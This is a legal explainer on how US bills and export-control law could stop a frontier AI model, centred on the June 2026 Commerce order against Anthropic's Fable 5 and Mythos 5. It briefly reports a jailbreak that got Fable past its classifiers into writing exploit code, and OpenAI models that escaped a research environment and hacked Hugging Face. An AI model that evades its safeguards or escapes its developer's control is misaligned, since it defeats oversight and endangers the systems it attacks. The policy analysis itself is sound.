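# How a government can prohibit the deployment of a frontier AI model, and the crime of deploying it anyway

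## What a deployment prohibition is and which laws and bills provide for one

A deployment prohibition is a government order that forbids a named developer from releasing a named artificial intelligence (AI) model, or from continuing to offer one that people already use. No US statute explicitly provides for such an order. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, and the proposals since then remain bills and drafts. The government did improvise a prohibition in June 2026, when it used export-control law to make Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suspend two of them for nearly three weeks. Two bills, one from the Senate in 2024 and one from the House in 2026, would make defying an order punishable by prison.

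### Frontier models and how they reach users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so most of the bills instead use the amount of computation that went into training the model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, which appears in the 2024 Senate bill, a 2025 bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 (according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, who co-wrote the bill).

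Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points out that better algorithms can make models much more capable without a matching rise in computation. A dangerous system may therefore fall below the computation threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though more efficient algorithms would be a reason to lower it.

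Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that, together with the program that runs them, make up a working model. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file and, with enough hardware, run the model without the developer's help. How much an order can achieve therefore depends a good deal on where the copies are.

Most people use frontier models through an API, sending requests over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The developer can end that access by switching off the service. Cloud companies often resell access to the same model from their own data centres, so an order has to stop them as well. An open-weight model is harder to withdraw because anyone can download the weights, and a later order to the developer doesn't affect the copies already on other people's machines.

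Developers also run models internally for research and coding, sometimes long before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A ban on deployment alone would not have applied to that model.

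### An order compared with a duty, a licence and a ban

A prohibition order applies to one developer and one model, based on a finding about that model. Most AI regulation, enacted or proposed, instead places general duties on every developer of a certain size. Other parts of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, pay for a yearly independent audit, and report serious safety incidents. A developer that neglected these duties would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but its model could stay on the market.

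The duties could lead to an order. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed outside evaluator, and an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

Under a licensing system, by contrast, nobody may release a model until an agency approves it. The closest bill is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone from deploying an advanced system without taking part in it. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But no clause makes release depend on the test results, so a developer that met these requirements could, under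 this law, release a model that did badly on every test. Biometric Update's phrase "pre-market approvals" therefore overstates what the bill requires.

A government can ban a whole class of systems without making a finding about any particular model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposal for such a ban on 3 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published by Sanders's office, describes a permanent prohibition on developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence" and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place. The ban covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that could easily be modified to do so.

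The drawback for enforcement is that someone must then prove that a given system meets the definition, and experts would dispute that in any trial. With a prohibition order, the agency has already decided which model may not be deployed, and the order names that model.

### Fines, prison and the accused person's state of mind

In civil enforcement, an agency or the Attorney General seeks a fine or a court order, usually against a company, and only has to show that a breach more likely than not occurred. In criminal enforcement, a prosecutor must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, normally including the accused person's state of mind, and a conviction can lead to prison.

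The bills use two different words for that state of mind. In the usual American sense, a person acts "knowingly" if they are aware of the facts that make the conduct an offence, even if they don't know the law. Acting "wilfully" (spelled "willfully" in the statutes) usually also requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful.

The 2024 Senate bill punishes knowing deployment and the FRONTIER Act punishes wilful violation, both with up to ten years in prison. On its face, the Senate bill's standard is easier for a prosecutor to meet.

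### The 2024 Senate bill

U.S. Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan (Democrats), and Angus King (independent) introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024. The bill was based on a framework they had published earlier. It lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended about two weeks later. The bill's findings cite testimony at a September 2023 Senate hearing that the government "may lack authorities" to respond to extreme risks from frontier models.

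The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. The office would have designed a test for developers to run on their own models before release. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (Office of Sen. Angus King, 2024) calls this a "take-home test". The developer would have submitted the results with a notice that it intended to deploy the model. The Under Secretary could then have opened a review of up to 90 days, and could have prohibited deployment after finding that the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could have requested another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

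King's office compared the process to CFIUS, the interagency committee that examines foreign investments for threats to national security, and promised a "presumption of approval". That phrase is not in the operative text, but the bill creates such a presumption because the review is optional and no clause expressly makes the developer wait for it to finish. So this was not quite a licence either, though the bill would have let the Commerce Department set timelines by regulation, and those might have required developers to wait.

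The Senate bill bars anyone from deploying a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited. Under Section 9, anyone who "knowingly deployed" one would face up to ten years in prison. A separate clause in that section provides for fines of up to $1 million a day for failure to comply with any part of the law. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the law.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

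Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Most of the bill concerns the general duties described above; the power to stop a model is in section 8.

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model if the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. The order may cover development and internal use as well as deployment, so in principle it could apply to an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face breach.

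The prohibition comes in two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and that order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a full written finding and lapses after 90 days, but the Secretary may renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding for each renewal.

A person who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation, faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both.

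The two bills address different situations. The Senate bill would have required a check before release, and a prohibition under it would have had no expiry date. Section 8 is an emergency power that the government could use before release or years afterwards, and a restriction under it lapses unless the Secretary keeps justifying it.

The FRONTIER Act would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government wanted to repeat what it did to Anthropic in June 2026 and gave that risk as its reason, it would have to use section 8. It could apparently still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign adversary.

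### The other proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down, and the Secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents. The bill creates no crime. Its text sets fines of up to $20 million for each day a company defies an order and up to $2 million a day for other breaches. Politico also reports the $20 million maximum as a daily fine, but the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports it as a fine per violation.

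The Sanders and Casar bill has the longest prison term, up to 20 years for individuals. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the bill's full text was not public when Sanders announced it, and Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called it "forthcoming". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in both houses later that month. It also lists criteria for superintelligence that differ from those in the sponsors' summary, including the ability to speed up AI research and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. The 20-year figure comes from the summary, so it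 is less certain than the figures for the two main bills.

Anthropic confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. The bill would cover Anthropic itself, along with other companies. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to stop a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

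Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Stan (2026) probably described the same draft in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft Stan described would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Neither account specifies any penalties.

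| Proposal | Date | Who may order | Maximum civil penalty | Criminal penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Senate bill (S. 5616) | 19 Dec 2024 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety | $1m a day | Up to 10 years for knowing deployment | Lapsed without a vote |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | $10m per violation, each day counted separately | For wilful violation, up to 10 years, a fine of up to $1m per violation, or both | In House committee; Trahan is revising it |
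| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | 23 July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | $20m a day for defying an order; $2m a day otherwise | None | In House committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | 29 Sept 2025 | No order needed; the ban covers developers outside the testing programme | Fine of at least $1m a day, with no upper limit | No prison term | Introduced; not enacted |
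| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Announced 3 Sept 2026 | No order needed; a new agency enforces the ban | No figure; "corporate death penalty" for companies | Up to 20 years, per the sponsors' summary | Introduced in both houses, per Crowell & Moring |
| Anthropic's draft | Reported 16 Oct 2026 | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not reported | Not reported | Draft |
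| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Reported Sept–Oct 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Draft |

In September 2026, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own safety bill.

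Since October, most of the activity has been in the House. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws in force, but no bill text had followed by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants his kill-switch bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

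Any bill that misses that date lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, and President Trump will still hold the veto. In that Congress, Representative Ro Khanna intends to propose criminal penalties for employees of AI companies who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, according to news reports that Crowell & Moring cite.

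## Using export-control law to stop a model: the Anthropic order of June 2026

The export-control law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026 mostly concerns goods and technical know-how that could help a foreign military. The department told the company to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

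### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

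Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an administration official as saying that the government then tried, and failed, to get Anthropic to pause the release.

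Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and suspended both models that evening.

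The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

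Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it used, which makes the claim fairly easy to check, whereas Commerce issued its order without publishing any evidence.

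### How access came back

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. The new letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

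So the model with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the government mainly cared about who was using the models, since it had approved every organisation on the Mythos list and could not approve each member of the public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider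 the old safeguards that strong, the case for the shutdown looks weaker.

The withdrawal came with conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the 30 June letter, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but the letter contains no criteria for deciding whether either had happened.

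### What an is-informed letter does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, publishes the Export Administration Regulations, and a company normally checks them to see whether its product and customer require a licence. BIS can also use an "is-informed" letter to notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain item or transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation.

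Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce keeps the letters private, and they often precede a public rule. The chip company Nvidia received some in 2025. The Anthropic letter was much broader because it covered every foreign person in the world.

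The licence requirement was only slightly milder than a ban. The company could apply for a licence, but under the regulation that Commerce cited, BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial". The order also had no end date; according to the clause-by-clause description in HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, it would have stayed in force until BIS revised or rescinded it.

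### The two powers that Commerce cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on "emerging and foundational technologies". The second is 15 CFR 744.22(b), a regulation on foreign military intelligence. Neither provision's text fully matches what Commerce did with it.

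Section 4817 allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes an is-informed letter well. But the Secretary may use them only on technology that an interagency process has already identified as essential to national security. In the text printed in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, that process must involve the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and it must "include a notice and comment period". The Secretary must also consider end uses, end users and the lists of restricted countries when setting the level of control, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that treats a Canadian paralegal and a Russian intelligence officer alike.

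On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had gone through this process. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reproduces the letter. The signatories included Obernolte and Lieu, who each introduced a bill on stopping AI models in July.

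Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, testified at a House budget hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that is-informed letters don't necessarily follow "the same kind of interagency process" as licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy Departments also review.

That answer may well be right for section 744.22(b), which has no such step. It doesn't settle the matter for section 4817, where the interagency work comes before the letter and determines which technologies the Secretary may control. Unless the government had already identified models like Fable through that process, the order's legal basis under section 4817 looks weak.

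Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence end use or end user in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It defines both terms narrowly. An end user must be an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU, and an end use must involve developing, producing, operating or maintaining items on certain military control lists.

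Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. It objects to the scope, because Commerce used a rule about specific countries to require a licence for every foreign person everywhere, which nobody had done before. Commerce could have replied that a spy agency would not sign up under its own name, so a country-by-country rule would be easy to evade. Commerce did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

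### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both powers apply only if there is an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a country. The order was most vulnerable on this point.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call such a release a "deemed export", because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, a company formed abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and it is "released" when the foreign person actually sees it.

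When someone in Paris asks Fable to fix a program, the prompt travels to a data centre, perhaps in Virginia, where the model processes it and sends back text. The user never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this exchange a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". The essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

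BIS had taken a similar view of cloud services for years. BIS (2009), an advisory opinion, considered providers that rent out computing capacity for customers to store data or run programs. As the lawyer Thomas DeButts summarised the opinion (DeButts (2014)), the service is not itself subject to the regulations so long as the provider exports no controlled software or technology. A later opinion, BIS (2014), dealt with a "cloud-based storefront" where customers use an application without downloading it, which is much closer to using a model through an API. Mayer Brown reads these two opinions and another from 2011 as consistently holding that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied widely on this position, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out.

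The opinions are not a perfect match, because none of them covers a program that can write new technical information on request. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* warned in 2011 that the first two covered only a limited range of scenarios.

The regulations also leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. Object code is the version of a program that a computer runs, while source code is the version that people write and read. BIS doesn't count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard essay treats access to a model as a comparable case. The comparison helps only with foreign nationals in the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For the user in Paris, the argument has to be that no part of the program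 was sent to them.

Congress seems to have had the same doubts. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of items subject to its regulations. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill supports that reading but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency arguably already has.

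Commerce has two main replies. One relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. If enough answers let a rival copy much of the model's ability, access starts to resemble a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay answers with the object-code comparison, arguing that object code isn't a controlled release merely because a laborious reconstruction is possible. It is also hard to see how distillation would make one ordinary user's question an export.

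The better reply is Rozenshtein's suggestion that a model's answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. The user undoubtedly receives the answer, so it is clearly released. A separate article in Just Security argues that frontier models can probably already generate information that falls under export controls.

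But this theory supports a control only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick's order also covered recipes and homework help. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a blanket ban would work, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The letter also named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention categories of output. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

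Sending a copy of the weights abroad or giving one to a foreign engineer fits the definitions fairly well. But Fable's weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented, so a control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers. Commerce needed the broad reading to take the model away from the public, and that reading had the least support.

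### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government over the order in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion is a litigation-technology start-up with employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the complaint, in which Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model "integral" to its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. According to The Next Web (2026), it asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

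Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". The Berman Amendment (50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3)) bars the President from using emergency economic powers to restrict such materials. Section 4817, one of the two powers in Lutnick's letter, incorporates this limit by saying that the Secretary "may not control under this subsection" any technology described in section 1702(b). Legion's argument is therefore stronger than the Harvard essay suggests, since the essay treats the amendment as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack. A court would still have to decide whether an AI model belongs in the same category as books and films.

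Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to vacate or enjoin. Federal courts usually dismiss a case as moot at that point. They make exceptions when the government is likely to repeat what it did, and Commerce had expressly reserved the right to do so. No court appears to have ruled on the export question since.

Anthropic had the most at stake, but it negotiated over the order rather than suing. HSF Kramer advises other companies to consider doing the same because it may be quicker. That is sensible advice for a company losing revenue every day, but it means the developer best placed to test this power in court has a strong reason not to. The government could then base its next order on the same untested reading of the law.

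### The penalties for defying the order

Commerce threatened Anthropic with criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg. The threat was based on 50 U.S.C. 4819, the penalties section of the Export Control Reform Act. A person who "willfully" violates the Act, a regulation or an order faces a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, according to the text in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The maximum prison term is twice that in either the 2024 Senate bill or the FRONTIER Act.

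The offence also covers attempts, conspiracies, and aiding or abetting. A convicted person can lose the right to export anything for up to ten years, and Commerce can extend that bar to affiliated companies.

Commerce can impose civil penalties itself, after offering a hearing within the agency. Each violation carries a maximum penalty of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Nobody has had to decide what counts as one violation when the "export" is access to a chatbot. If each foreign user counted as one, giving 10,000 of them access could expose the company to $3 billion in penalties. Commerce can also revoke a company's licences and forbid it to export any controlled items.

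A temporary denial order is faster. BIS can issue one without first hearing from the company if it shows that the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation. The order lasts up to 180 days, BIS can renew it, and it typically bars the company from all trade in items subject to the regulations. If access to a model counts as an export, a denial order against a defiant developer could threaten much of its foreign business, well beyond the disputed model.

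The state of mind that the government must prove depends on the provision. A crime under section 4819 requires wilfulness, whose exact meaning the courts have worked out. Many of the regulations use the lower standard of "knowledge", which they define to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Investigators can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts, so a company can't protect itself by declining to ask who its customer is.

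An is-informed letter removes much of this difficulty. The general prohibition in section 744.22(a) applies only if the exporter has knowledge of the military-intelligence use. Under paragraph (b), a company that BIS has informed needs the licence whatever it knows or believes about its customers. The letter is also strong evidence of wilfulness, because a chief executive who kept Fable running on 13 June could hardly have claimed not to know about the order. They might still have argued that it was invalid or did not cover API access.

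Knowledge matters more for other companies. Section 4819 forbids anyone to sell, transfer, store or service an item subject to the regulations "with knowledge that a violation" has occurred or is about to occur. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Fable through their clouds, but Lutnick's letter went only to Anthropic. If Anthropic had defied the order, a cloud company that learned of it from the news and kept hosting the model would have risked liability too, again assuming that access counts as an export.

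The recent prosecutions most closely related to AI involve chips. In August 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran the California company ALX Solutions, for allegedly shipping advanced Nvidia processors to China without licences. They faced up to 20 years in prison under the Export Control Reform Act. In December 2025 the department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, using false paperwork about the goods and their destinations. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

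In chip-smuggling cases, the hard part is tracing hidden shipments and proving who knew where they were going. If a developer openly kept a banned model online, prosecutors would have little trouble proving what it did. They would have to spend most of their effort on whether the conduct was an export, which nobody disputes when processors are shipped abroad.

### What export law offers a regulator, and where it fits badly

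The main attraction of export-control law is speed. Commerce acted three days after the models' release, and they were offline the same evening, with no hearing, rulemaking or judge involved. Commerce also has investigators who can issue subpoenas, search and seize goods, make arrests and set up undercover companies. BIS's enforcement budget was $122 million when Kessler testified, and the bureau was asking for $301 million. A new AI office would take years to build similar enforcement capacity.

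The threat also works on other companies. Kessler told the House, S&P Global reports, that developers have learned that BIS can restrict a model's distribution if they ignore the June executive order, which lets them show new models to the government before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. But on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary scheme has in effect become a licensing system.

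As a safety measure, though, export law has a gap, because it applies to foreigners. An American criminal with a working jailbreak is as dangerous to an American hospital as a foreign criminal, and Lutnick's order did not forbid Anthropic to serve him. The models became unavailable in the United States only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. During the shutdown it changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data, according to HSF Kramer. A developer that already had such data could obey an identical order and keep the model running for every American customer.

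The rule on foreign employees also works against safety. Anthropic employs foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the weights could keep some of the people needed to fix the fault from working on it. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks into the shutdown.

Export controls largely do not cover published weights. Under section 734.7 of the BIS regulations, unclassified technology and software are no longer subject to export control once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Anthropic sold access to Fable but never published the model itself, so the Harvard essay's suggestion that the company could have used this exception seems doubtful. The exception fits an open-weight model much better, and Commerce would have no clear power to act after such a model's release. It is less clear whether a letter could stop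 a developer from posting the weights in the first place, because they would not be public until they were posted.

BIS is also the wrong office to judge whether a model is dangerous. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that BIS, which can restrict frontier models, is not mainly an evaluation agency, and that CAISI evaluates them but cannot restrict them. Kessler told the House that CAISI was responsible for assessing models, but he did not say what it had found before Lutnick signed the letter.

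The secrecy of an is-informed letter suits its usual target, a chip sale that the government would rather not discuss in public, much better than it suits a product with hundreds of millions of users. Customers learned of the order from Anthropic, and the text became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Other developers had no standard to check their own models against. Section 4819 guarantees a company a hearing only before Commerce imposes a civil penalty, and by then the company has already taken the risk of disobeying.

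## Deciding to prohibit: who decides, on what finding and on what evidence

Commerce took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 without publishing any evidence that the model was dangerous. The bills would require an official or a judge to make a specified finding first, which differs from bill to bill. Under the 2024 Senate bill, the finding concerned how much a model helps people build certain weapons. The FRONTIER Act requires the prospect of mass casualties or enormous losses, and the AI Kill Switch Act requires that something has already gone wrong.

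### The 2024 Senate bill: comparison with a baseline

Under the 2024 Senate bill, most of the evidence would have come from a test that developers ran on their own models. The Under Secretary for AI safety would have had a year to design the test with agencies such as the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency.

The test had to measure whether a model's outputs raised chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a baseline. The bill defined the baseline as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. Researchers usually call the difference "uplift". They can measure it by giving two groups the same task, letting only one use the model, and comparing how many people in each group succeed.

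Anthropic's main defence in June was that other models, including one of its smallest, could do what Fable had done. Under the Senate bill, that would have helped only if the other models fell below the computing threshold, because the bill's baseline is having no frontier model at all. If five companies sold equally dangerous models, the Under Secretary could prohibit any of them. That seems right as a safety rule, since otherwise the first dangerous release would excuse all the later ones, but it also lets the Under Secretary single out one company.

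During the 90-day review, the Under Secretary would have scored the results against a standardised rubric that covered whether the model had sufficient safeguards. A prohibition would have depended on whether the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the five kinds to national security, so uplift alone would not have been enough. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to be imminent.

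The bill's list of five risks omitted loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer's direction. A review could begin only after the developer gave notice. A company that released a model without giving notice would have faced daily fines, but no prison term under the clause on prohibited models, because its model would not have been prohibited. The bill also had no clear way to stop a model whose dangers emerged a year after release.

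### The FRONTIER Act: imminent catastrophic risk

The finding for a final order under the FRONTIER Act is much more demanding. The Secretary of Commerce must find all of the following:

- The developer's work on the model creates a "foreseeable and material risk" of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
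- In that incident, the model would give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.
- The risk is "present or impending", which is the bill's whole definition of "imminent".

The last condition is unclear because "present" describes the risk, not the harm. A model that could help someone attack a power grid next year arguably poses a risk that is present today. On that reading, "imminent" would exclude very little. A court would probably resist that reading, since the bill uses "catastrophic risk" for developers' ordinary duties and adds "imminent" for emergency orders. But the bill doesn't specify how soon the harm would have to occur.

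The phrase "not publicly available" raises a similar problem when a rival's chatbot gives the same help. The bill excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that help from a rival's chatbot doesn't count as publicly available. Anthropic's June defence would therefore have been weak here too, although a lawyer could argue for a different reading of the wording.

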